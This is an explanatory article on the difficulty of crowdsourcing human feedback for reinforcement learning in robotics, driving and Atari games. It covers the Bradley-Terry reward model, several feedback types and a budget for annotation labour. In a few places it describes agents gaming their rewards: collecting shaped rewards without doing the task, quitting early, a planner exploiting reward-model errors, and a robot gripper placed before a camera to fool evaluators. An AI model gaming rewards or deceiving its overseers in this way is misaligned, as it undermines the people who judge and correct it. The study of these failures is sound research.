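# Crowdsourcing Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning in Robotics, Driving and Games: Why It Is Hard at Scale

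## What the feedback is and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen), picks an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, and training gradually changes the policy to increase the return.

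In reinforcement learning, a programmer normally writes the formula for the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch and judge what the agent does, and a second program learns the reward from their judgments. For simulated robots, cars and game players, people mostly compare two short video clips and choose the better one. A researcher can make several hundred of these comparisons in an hour. Collecting tens of thousands requires crowd workers, who are paid annotators from a broad pool with no expertise in the task or in machine learning, and relying on them causes much of the difficulty.

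### Why the reward is hard to write

Driving has no built-in score like a video game's, so Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, wrote a reward for three simulated driving scenes. After several revisions, it had eight terms. The reward adds the distance the car covers at each step, 20 points for reaching the goal, and 0.3 for each step in the lane that leads there. It subtracts 40 for a collision, 6 for leaving the road or driving the wrong way, 1 for each lane change, and 0.3 for every step that passes. The eighth term rewards finishing near the goal.

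These numbers have consequences that are easy to miss. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so a car waiting outside the goal's lane loses 3 points a second, and after about 13 seconds it has lost as many points as it would in a crash. The near-goal term, as printed, is the smaller of 10 and a fifth of the distance to the goal. If that means the distance remaining, a car that stops 20 metres short earns 4 points, while one that stops 5 metres short earns only 1. This may only be a misprint, but people do make such mistakes when writing rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight simple sanity checks on published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards.

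A reward for success alone is often too rare to learn from, so designers use reward shaping, which adds rewards for things that usually go along with success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that an agent can then collect the added rewards without ever doing the task, or quit a game early to avoid losing points. This is usually called reward hacking.

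People can also show an agent what to do, but they can't easily demonstrate how a one-legged robot should do a backflip, even though they can recognise a good one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this case. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human answers that took under an hour to give. The comparison slightly favours human feedback, because the researchers gave the answers themselves and knew exactly what they wanted to see.

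### From judgments to a policy

A person can't score every step. Agents of this kind may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The way round this is to collect a small number of judgments, fit a reward model to them (a learned function that predicts the reward), and let the reward model do the scoring. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning from preferences between behaviours to two groups who arrived at it independently in 2011. The version that most later work builds on comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It runs like this:

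1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the computer records its observations and actions.
2. The software cuts segments out of the recording. A segment is a short run of consecutive steps, which annotators usually see as a video clip of a few seconds.
3. The software sends out queries. A query is one question put to an annotator, and here it asks for a comparison: which of two segments is better, or are they equal? In the 2017 system the annotator could also answer "can't tell", and the researchers left those pairs out of the data.
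4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for each step such that the segments people preferred come out with the higher return.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards.

Then the cycle starts again with the improved policy. In the 2017 system these steps ran at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a person. Other projects work offline, labelling a fixed set of recorded behaviour once and then training on it. Either way, this saves a lot of human time. Training the backflip took less than an hour of human judging for about 70 hours of simulated experience.

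Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) gives an example with a robot arm and a planner, a program that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. One of the authors labelled 300 pairs of clips of the arm at a drawer. The study's human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that got a decision, and the reward models fitted to them predicted unseen comparisons better than any others in the study. But when the planner searched hard, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, with the arm pulling about 10 cm short of the handle. The study was small and used an expert labeller, and hard search helped on another of its tasks, but the drawer result suggests that correct answers to queries are not enough by themselves.

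### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from "A is better" to a number for every step, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write R(A) for the return that the reward model predicts for segment A, that is, its predicted rewards added up over all the steps in the clip. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

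$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 50% if the returns are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess turn the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way.

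Fitting the reward model means making the answers that people gave as probable as possible under this formula. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all answered queries:

$$L = -\sum \left( \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \right)$$

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the annotator chose A. The values are swapped if the annotator chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. An annotator who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 1.31, so an answer that goes against the model's prediction changes the network more. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, uses the same formula and loss, as do Yuan and colleagues.

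The formula misdescribes people in two ways. The smaller problem is that its predicted chance of an error falls to almost zero when one clip is far better, whereas real annotators sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted chance of choosing the better clip at 95%.

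The bigger problem is that people may not judge by adding up rewards at all. Suppose the cars in two clips cover the same distance and pick up the same penalties, but one clip ends on an open road and the other ends with the car speeding towards a parked lorry. The returns are equal, so the formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, yet almost every viewer would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls regret the better model of true human preferences.

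*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the summed-reward and regret accounts coincide when the clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode, and involve no chance. Clips cut from the middle of a drive usually fail the first two conditions. But regret is hard to judge, because the annotator has to know what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026) questions whether people can do this in complicated environments and suggests an intermediate account, in which they weigh the summed reward together with where the clip ends. It also notes that most work still assumes summed reward alone.

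The 2017 instructions came close to asking annotators to follow the formula. They told annotators to decide only on events they saw in the clip, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the real reward hidden from the agent. Most of the annotators were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They answered 700 queries for a robotics run and 5,500 for a game. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and annotators took three to five seconds on average to answer, so a run took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Five hours at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with $25 for a game's computing.

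To provide a baseline for people's answers, the researchers also used a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query by choosing the clip with the higher return under the environment's built-in reward. The literature calls these answers synthetic labels. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient on the robotics tasks, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. People did clearly better there, apparently because the instructions asked them to favour a robot standing upright.

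Human labels did worse than synthetic ones more often in the games. In most games, they performed about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, a game of hopping across a pyramid of cubes, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also lists Breakout as a failure, but synthetic labels fell well short of the real reward there too, so the annotators were not clearly the cause. On Enduro, a racing game, human labels did better than synthetic ones because the agent rarely overtakes a car by luck, and people gave it credit just for getting closer.

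Christiano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the shortfall in the games. Contractors made mistakes, those labelling the same run were inconsistent with one another, and their uneven pace could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the agent's experience. For Qbert, they thought that short clips might be confusing. They did not test these explanations separately, and they compared a single run with human feedback against an average of three or five other runs, so a small gap on any one game could be noise. However, they attributed the irregular progress of Hopper, a one-legged robot, to one contractor who strayed from the usual labelling schedule, which fits the explanation about uneven pace.

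Yuan and colleagues later did get better play on Qbert from crowd labels than from synthetic ones, using recorded games.

Scripted teachers are free and don't get tired, so researchers still rely on them. But their judgments differ from people's in more than accuracy. *B-Pref* therefore built mistakes into its simulated annotators. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's return printed above it, as a tiebreaker for ambiguous pairs. Most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return in those pairs, because high-scoring motion can look clumsy. An annotator who disagrees with the built-in reward isn't necessarily wrong.

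### What is different from labelling text

Human feedback is best known from chatbots, where annotators compare two written answers. They can skim a text and reread a doubtful sentence, but a clip of a walking robot has to play out before anyone can tell whether the robot fell. Chatbot answers also normally reply to the same prompt, whereas two segments of behaviour generally start from different situations, so the annotator has to separate how well the agent acted from how favourable its starting situation was.

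The annotator may also not know the task. Few people have a view on how a simulated hand should twirl a pen, whereas anyone who can read has some idea of what makes a good answer to a question. Christiano and colleagues (2017) had contractors play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, because short clips often don't reveal what the game is about. Videos also leave out some things that matter. The built-in robotics rewards penalize large torques (twisting forces at the joints), and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people can't see torque. Yuan and colleagues asked their annotators to prefer robots that move far "while minimizing energy costs", which is hard to judge from a video.

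Each answer also has to cover many steps. A walking clip in the data of Yuan and colleagues runs to 200 steps, or four seconds, so a single comparison of two clips covers 400 steps. If the annotator chose the left clip because the robot on the right stumbled at step 150, the answer doesn't record that reason. The reward model can learn it only from many other comparisons in which robots did and didn't stumble. Preferences between long texts have the same problem to a degree. Christiano and colleagues found that, on the robotics tasks, asking about single frames instead would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result.

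### Uni-RLHF, and four difficulties of scale

Among the projects described here, the largest open attempt to crowdsource this feedback is Uni-RLHF, which Yuan and colleagues at Tianjin University and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab presented in 2024. It consists of a web platform on which annotators give several kinds of feedback, a set of crowd-labelled datasets, and code for training agents on them offline. About 100 paid workers, aged 18 to 45 and without experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, supplied the labels. The datasets cover 30 tasks in simulated robotics, driving and Atari games, though the project's web page, *Uni-RLHF* (2024), lists 32. They contain about 62,000 queries, with 2,000 for nearly every task, and more than 15 million steps of behaviour. Researchers still use the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used synthetic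 labels for its main experiments and the Uni-RLHF labels to test its method on feedback from real people.

Going from a few contractors to a hundred crowd workers raises four difficulties: effort, the interface, the variety of feedback, and differences in quality between workers. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that comparing several hundred to several thousand pairs per task took too much effort for real-world problems. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of the about 700 comparisons used to train a robot just to walk forward. The interface matters because annotators judge what the screen shows them. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it.

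The variety of feedback types makes collection and training harder. A comparison of two clips doesn't show how much better one is, or in what respect. Richer kinds of feedback, such as ratings, marked moments and highlighted objects, can provide more information, but each needs its own screen, instructions and training method.

When several people label the same data, their answers can conflict, a quality problem that doesn't arise with a single careful labeller. *PrefMoE* (2026) gives an example in which one annotator prefers the first of two robot clips, another prefers the second, a third calls them equal and a fourth gives no label. The standard method fits a single reward model to all of these answers, as if one person had given them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports that its method struggled on the Uni-RLHF labels, and suggests as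 a likely explanation that the crowd's answers reflect several different preferences at once.

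## Choosing what annotators are asked to give

The kind of answer a project collects determines what annotators see, what instructions they need and how training uses their answers. Changing it later usually means labelling everything again. Projects usually collect comparisons. The alternatives are meant to get more information from the time a person spends watching, but most of them require more judgment or skill.

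### Comparisons

The annotator watches two clips and answers "left", "right" or "equal", which sets the two μ values in the Bradley-Terry loss. Yuan and colleagues note that the loss also accepts weaker preferences, so a project that offers "slightly better" as an answer can store it as (0.75, 0.25) instead of (1, 0). Some interfaces let people compare groups of clips on a map of behaviours, but most show one pair at a time.

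To compare two clips, a crowd worker needs an idea of the goal but no scale or special vocabulary. However, each answer gives very little information. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, the information in one coin toss, and allowing ties raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Comparing two walking clips of 200 steps each therefore yields at most 0.004 bits per step. All 2,000 comparisons for a typical Uni-RLHF task come to at most 3,170 bits, or about 400 bytes, the size of five or six lines of plain text. The real figure is lower because predictable answers carry less information. If one could guess the winning clip with 95% confidence, the answer carries about 0.29 bits on average.

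Comparisons also leave out how good the clips are. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an annotator can't say that one clip is better but both are bad. A tie between two excellent walks looks the same in the data as a tie between two falls. The learning algorithm therefore can't determine from comparisons alone how far the agent still is from what people want.

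### Ratings

For a rating, the annotator watches one clip and grades it, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The software stores the grade as a whole number, counting up from 0. With five grades, a rating can carry up to 2.32 bits of information about the clip.

Turning grades into rewards takes an extra step, because nobody knows what return corresponds to "good". White and colleagues use the reward model to predict a return for every rated clip, then rescale these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They place the boundaries between grades so that each grade holds as many clips as the annotator put there. If the annotator called 30 of 100 clips bad, 50 neutral and 20 good, the first boundary falls between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns, and the second between the 80th and 81st.

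The chance that a clip with rescaled return R̃ receives grade i is

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - b_i)(\tilde R - b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - b_j)(\tilde R - b_{j+1})}}$$

Here b_i and b_{i+1} are the lower and upper boundaries of the grade, and k is the assumed consistency of the annotators. Between a grade's boundaries, the product of the two brackets is negative, so the exponent is positive, and largest at the midpoint. With five equally wide grades and k = 30, a clip at 0.5 has a 62% chance of receiving the middle grade, 19% for each neighbouring grade and about 0.5% for each extreme. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the annotator chose. For this clip, the middle grade would add 0.48 to the loss and "very bad" would add 5.28.

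*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method for grades from 1 to 10. It treats the grade as a number and minimises the squared difference between it and the predicted return. This assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. White and colleagues avoid this assumption by fitting the boundaries between grades.

White and colleagues found that people rated clips faster than they compared them, although comparing is often assumed to be easier. Their 20 participants were unfamiliar with the simulated robots. Each worked on one of three robots and spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order, with a break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and there were only two possible ratings. Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons.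 The gap was widest for Cheetah, a running robot, where each comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. In the questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, but on the whole they liked the two methods equally, and one preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Participants gave more ratings than comparisons per minute, but they got through more clips when comparing (17.4 a minute) because each comparison covers two clips. If ties were allowed, the maximum information per minute was nearly the same, at 13.8 bits for comparisons and 14.0 for two-grade ratings. Ratings with more grades would give more information per minute than comparisons if people could use them just as quickly, but the user study didn't test that.

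The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. White and colleagues also plotted the three best participants separately. Ratings consistently produced better agents in that group, but this is weak evidence because the participants were chosen by their results. One participant's ratings for Cheetah produced an agent with a final score below −10, while most others ended above 20. Crowd workers can misunderstand a task with either method.

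The best number of grades to offer is less clear. In a study by White and colleagues, one author rated Cheetah clips with two to eight grades, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. With synthetic ratings, more grades helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one. The researchers suspect that badly placed boundaries between the synthetic grades caused the second result.

For a crowd, the main weakness of ratings is that everyone has to share a scale. A strict annotator and a lenient one can agree completely on which of two clips is better and still grade both differently. Fitting the boundaries to the grades handles this for one person, but if several people's ratings go into the same pool, the reward model sees only contradictions. One person's standards may also drift over a long session. White and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with lopsided data, since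 some grades may end up with far more clips than others. And ratings say nothing about which of two "good" clips is better. (People can also grade an agent live, with a slider or a mouse, but this belongs with collection during training.)

### Comparing one quality at a time

If one robot walks faster and the other walks more steadily, two careful annotators may disagree about which is better. Annotators can instead compare the robots on one attribute at a time. Yuan and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of clips of a walking robot and asked which clip was stronger in each of five attributes: speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and humanness. Each answer is stored as a pair of numbers, encoded as for an ordinary comparison, so viewing one pair of clips can give up to 7.9 bits. In practice it gives less, because a faster robot will often have a longer stride too.

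Training takes three steps:

1. A network learns to give each clip a strength from 0 to 1 for every attribute. It uses the Bradley-Terry model separately for each one.
2. The researcher picks a target, for example full speed and medium torso height. The software then generates new comparisons in which the clip whose strengths lie closer to the target wins.
3. A reward model learns from these generated comparisons, with the target as an extra input.

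"Closer" here means straight-line distance, which can give odd results. Suppose the target is 1.0 for speed and 0.5 for height. Clip A has strengths of 0.9 and 0.9, and clip B has 0.6 and 0.5. Clip B counts as closer, at a distance of 0.40 against 0.41, although A is much faster and the researcher may not care that its torso is a little high.

The resulting policy could change its behaviour on request. When Yuan and colleagues changed the target every 200 steps during a 1,000-step run, the robot's speed and torso height followed. For humanness, which no formula measures, they made three videos with low, medium and high targets and asked five people to pick the most and least human-like. All five picked the high-target video as the most human-like, and four picked the low-target video as the least. This human evidence comes from only three videos of one robot, and the experiment doesn't show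 whether five attribute answers train a better agent than one overall comparison.

Attributes are harder for crowd workers to label because the definitions can be awkward. For leg preference, "stronger" means that the left leg drags the right one along, "weaker" means the reverse, and a normal walk counts as equal. Annotators are also instructed to mark a robot that falls or shakes as weaker in stride, so if they comply, their stride labels partly reflect balance.

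Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name the qualities themselves. The annotator watches two complete attempts at a task, writes down what distinguishes them ("speed", "carefulness", "formality of setup") and says which attempt is better on each. The data hold a list of phrases, each with its own comparison. One reward model handles all the phrases by taking the text as an input:

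$$L = -\sum_{k} \log \sigma\big( r(\text{better on } l_k \mid l_k) - r(\text{worse on } l_k \mid l_k) \big)$$

Here l_k is the k-th phrase, r is the predicted score of an attempt for that phrase, and σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model. The sum runs over all the phrases the annotator used for the pair. Because the network starts from a model already trained on images and language, it can treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as nearly the same thing, which a separate reward model for each phrase couldn't do.

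Torne and colleagues then train the policy to imitate recorded attempts, with each attempt's scores as an extra input. To get good behaviour, they set this input to high scores. They argue that adding the scores into a single reward would make reward hacking more likely and prevent them from steering the robot afterwards. Their method beat success-only rewards and ordinary comparisons by 38 percentage points on four tasks with a real robot arm, such as folding shorts and setting a table, and two in simulation.

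Annotators can make another judgment on the same pair without watching it again, so each viewing can yield several labels. This saves the most time when the videos are long. But a person or program then has to merge the synonyms and choose which phrases the policy should use. And if no annotator thinks to mention a quality, such as noise, the reward has no score for it.

### Marks on a timeline

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had recordings that people could hardly compare, because each five-minute episode had its own room layout, conversation and tasks. The episodes took place in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, responds. The setter was a human, and the solver was an agent that had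 first learned to imitate human players.

Asking which of two episodes is better makes little sense if the solver builds a tower in one and answers questions about furniture in the other. The researchers considered having people repeat the same interaction from the same starting point. But that is hard with real robots, because someone has to put everything back. Long interactions also diverge even from identical starts.

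So they asked raters to judge moments within a single episode. The rater scrolled through the recording, saw what the solver saw, read the dialogue, and placed a positive mark wherever the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards it. Clear mistakes and irrelevant actions got negative marks. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, then picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck were all positive, while picking up something else or knocking objects over was negative. The rater also marked each thing the solver said.

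The software stores a list of times, each with a plus or a minus. To learn from them, Abramson and colleagues compare an episode with itself at two different moments, which they call inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling. A network gives a score U to the episode up to any moment. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the loss depends on the marks between them:

- If all the marks are positive, the loss is −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)), which pushes the later score up.
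- If all the marks are negative, the loss is −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)), which pushes the later score down.
- If there are no marks, the loss is C(U(t₂) − U(t₁))², which keeps the two scores close. C is a constant that sets how much this matters.
- If there are marks of both kinds, training skips the pair.

Suppose the solver picks up a tissue roll at second 10 and drops it at second 20, and the rater marks both. The network learns that the score should be higher at second 15 than at second 5, and lower at second 25 than at second 15. It learns nothing directly from comparing seconds 5 and 25, because one mark between them is for an improvement and the other is for a setback.

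The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score, U(t+1) − U(t). If the agent repeatedly picks up the roll and drops it, the gains and losses roughly cancel, so it can't collect much reward by repeating an easy step.

The raters placed 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total about 30,000 hours of recordings. An episode had only 1.2 raters on average, so most had no second rater's marks to compare with the first's. The researchers also created artificial mistakes during training by swapping in an instruction or a reply from another episode, which nearly always made the behaviour wrong.

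How they turned the marks into rewards also mattered. In another version, a network predicted at each step whether a rater would place a plus, a minus or nothing, and the agent received the predicted mark as its reward. That agent did better than pure imitation but significantly worse than the agent trained with the inter-temporal loss.

In live tests, people gave the agents instructions and judged whether they succeeded. The agent trained with the marks succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper reports as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others. It clearly beat the agent trained only by imitation, and roughly doubled that agent's success rate on a scripted test of placing one object next to another. Another agent, trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but struggled with instructions people made up.

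Marks work well when a rater can recognise progress as it happens. The rater doesn't have to remember two episodes, but must track the current instruction and decide which moments deserve a mark. Every mark counts equally, whether the solver finished the job or just entered the right room. Abramson and colleagues warn that this can make an agent short-sighted. If a solver has to move a chair to reach the duck, and raters usually mark moving furniture as a mistake, the agent may learn never to move the chair. Gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

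### Key moments and boxes

Some feedback identifies what matters without rating the agent's performance. To mark key moments, an annotator watches one clip and selects the important frames, such as when an agent picks up a key or turns towards a door, and the software stores their time steps. Yuan and colleagues' method uses these key moments to train a network, rather than a reward model, to predict from any state what the nearest key moment looks like. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input to guide it towards the next intermediate goal.

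They tested this on two simulated mazes with crowd-labelled data. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert, key moments raised the average score from 59.5 to 131.7 in the medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the large one. These are big gains, but each average comes from three runs, and the large-maze results overlap, with a spread of 25 points without key moments and 60 with them. The baseline was the same algorithm without key moments, so the test doesn't show whether key moments work better than comparisons.

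The hard part for a crowd worker is deciding what counts as a key moment. The maze instructions give general examples that don't help in a maze, such as a person appearing or the camera switching, and then ask for "key movements, turns, and other dynamics". Two workers could easily follow these instructions and mark different frames.

Boxes show the agent where to look. The annotator draws rectangles around the important objects in a picture, and the software stores the coordinates of the corners. Uni-RLHF can reduce this work by having an object detector draw all the boxes first, so the annotator only removes the irrelevant ones. A network then learns to produce a map of the important areas, which is added to the policy's image input as an extra layer. Like key moments, boxes help the policy but don't rate its behavior.

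Removing boxes takes little effort, but it requires an understanding of the game. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the annotator should keep the people, the monsters and the key but remove the ladders as distractions. A crowd worker who thinks the player needs to see the ladders to climb them would reasonably keep them. The researchers built the tool for boxes but tested only comparisons, attributes and key moments in their training experiments.

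### Demonstrations and corrections

In a demonstration, the person controls the agent to show it what to do. In a correction, the person improves on something the agent did badly, perhaps by pushing a robot arm into the right position. Both produce a sequence of states and actions, which contains far more information than a comparison.

The simplest way to use a demonstration is imitation, which trains the policy to choose the action the person chose and needs no reward model. To train a reward model instead, Metz and colleagues turn demonstrations and corrections into comparisons that no annotator has to judge. They pair each demonstration with random behaviour and label the demonstration as better, and they label each correction as better than the behaviour it corrects. They can then train on both kinds of comparison with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

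The Playhouse team collected corrections from real people. A second person watched from the agent's point of view, took over when the agent was clearly failing, completed the task and handed control back. The team also recorded who was in control at each step, which showed where the agent was weakest.

Demonstrations take the most skill of any feedback type here. The annotator needs suitable controls and enough practice to perform the task well, and for some behaviours, such as the one-legged robot's backflip, practice may not be enough. A crowd worker with a keyboard can play an Atari game but can barely control a simulated hand that has 24 separate movements. Corrections take similar skill, although the annotator only has to take over for the difficult part.

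### Which type teaches the most

The amount of information in an answer matters less if the answer is often wrong. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that includes a rationality coefficient, β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

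At β = 0 the person answers at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the better clip. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary formula, which many researchers use for every type of feedback. If A's return is 1 higher than B's, a person with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 chooses A 99.3% of the time.

Setting β too high assumes that people are more reliable than they are, and does more harm than setting it too low. With β = 5, picking B by mistake adds 5.01 to the loss instead of 1.31, so the reward model changes far more to fit the mistake. Setting β too low makes the model more cautious. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

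To estimate β, they told the person what the reward was and asked for feedback that followed it. They collected five answers for each of four known rewards, chose the β that best explained them, and then collected five more answers about an unknown reward. In simulated grid mazes, this worked far better than assuming β = 1 when the simulated person was unreliable, and nearly as well as knowing the true β. Results from a study with real people also favoured fitting β. Twenty extra answers would cost little in a large collection, though a grid maze is much simpler than a driving scene.

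They also found that a demonstration is more informative than a comparison when the person is careful, but less informative when the person is very unreliable, even if β is the same for both. So the common plan of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons won't suit every crowd.

Metz and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these studies in 2025, entirely with simulated feedback. They tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description in ten environments, including walking robots and driving. One kind of description rates a whole group of similar states and actions, roughly like saying "positions like these are bad", and the other compares two such groups. They generated 10,000 examples of each type of feedback from the built-in reward or from agents that had already mastered the task.

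No type of feedback was best in every case. The two kinds of description generally gave the best agents, but demonstrations did best for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Other types often matched or beat comparisons. Adding errors degraded the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from descriptions. But Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people, since the simulated ones depend on a program that sorts states into groups.

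These results are measured by the number of examples, without accounting for the effort each one takes. At the speed measured by White and colleagues, a person might answer 10,000 comparisons in about 19 hours, whereas 10,000 good demonstrations could take weeks of skilled work. The simulated errors were also random, while a crowd's errors often have a pattern, such as favouring speed over safety. The study shows that several types of feedback can work when the answers are good, but not which type is most useful per hour of a crowd worker's time.

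In Metz and colleagues' tests, as with the robot arm at the drawer, a reward model could look accurate and still lead to poor behaviour. The learned rewards for Ant, a four-legged robot, followed the true ones closely, but the agent did poorly. The match was weaker for Humanoid, a human-shaped robot, yet the agent came close to expert performance. A project should therefore train an agent and watch how it behaves before using a pilot to choose a feedback type.

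### Combining several types

Each type of feedback misses something, but training one reward model on several types is hard, partly because they don't all describe the same thing. Ratings on a fixed scale set the overall level of the rewards, but comparisons don't, because adding 10 to every clip's return changes none of the predicted answers. Timeline marks produce a score whose changes become the reward, and key moments and boxes don't produce a reward.

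If a project collects only comparisons, a wrong value for the reliability parameter β may do little harm, because a reward model with no fixed scale can compensate. Halving β and doubling every reward, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged. But when comparisons and demonstrations train the same rewards, one scale has to fit both. If demonstrations are less reliable than comparisons but the model treats them as equally reliable, it will give the demonstrations too much weight.

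Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of feedback and averaged the predictions of all six. In another version, they gave less weight to less certain predictions. For HalfCheetah, the running robot, the combination matched the best single type. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it did no better than the average of the single types and sometimes did worse. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better than all six, but there is no reliable method yet for choosing them.

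### A rule for choosing

A sensible rule is to use the simplest type of answer that crowd workers can give reliably and that still captures the difference that matters to the project. When two clips show the same task from similar starting points, this is usually a comparison. Ratings make sense when the team needs to know whether behaviour is good enough, or when most pairs look too similar to compare quickly. They work best with a few clearly described grades and the same annotators throughout.

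If annotators keep disagreeing because they value different things, asking about each quality separately is better than collecting more overall comparisons. Marks on a timeline suit long episodes with different goals, as long as progress is visible. Key moments are worth trying when the agent gets lost on the way to a distant goal. Demonstrations and corrections are best left to people who can do the task. A few demonstrations or corrections can give the agent a starting point that crowd workers then judge.

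Most large collections still use comparisons, mainly for practical reasons. Yuan and colleagues chose them for their big study because they apply to almost any task and because training crowd workers to give them is cheap. The same three buttons work for a walking robot, a car and a boxing game. Strict and lenient annotators don't need to agree on a scale, and existing training code accepts the answers as they are. For the attribute study, by contrast, the researchers had to write five definitions for just one robot.

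## Estimating the labour and choosing the clips

A project that has chosen to collect comparisons must also decide how many to pay for and which pairs of clips to show. The number of comparisons largely determines the wage bill. The choice of pairs affects how much the reward model learns from each answer and how often annotators can see any difference between the clips.

### The budget

The number of paid hours is roughly

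$$H = \frac{Q \cdot A \cdot s \cdot (1 + c)}{3600 \cdot (1 - d)} + W \cdot t$$

Q is the number of queries, A is the number of annotators who answer each one, and s is the number of seconds an answer takes. Annotators also answer check items, which are queries that experts have already answered, and c is the number of check items per ordinary query. d is the share of answers the project will throw away, W is the number of workers, and t is the number of hours of training each worker needs.

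Uni-RLHF (Yuan et al.) collected 2,000 comparisons of 4-second clips for one walking-robot task. Watching every pair once takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours, if both clips play at the same time, and 4.4 hours if they play one after the other.

Yuan and colleagues don't report how long their workers took per query or what they earned, so the other figures are assumptions. People took three to five seconds to answer in the 2017 experiments and about seven in White and colleagues' user study, both with clips of one to two seconds. It therefore seems reasonable to allow four seconds to watch a 4-second clip and another four to decide. The table assumes a wage of $15 an hour and adds one cost at a time.

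| Cost added | Total hours | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| Watching each pair once, both clips together | 2.2 | $33 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 4.4 | $67 |
| Three annotators per query | 13.3 | $200 |
| One check item for every ten queries | 14.7 | $220 |
| 15% of answers thrown away | 17.3 | $259 |
| Half an hour of training for each of six workers | 20.3 | $304 |

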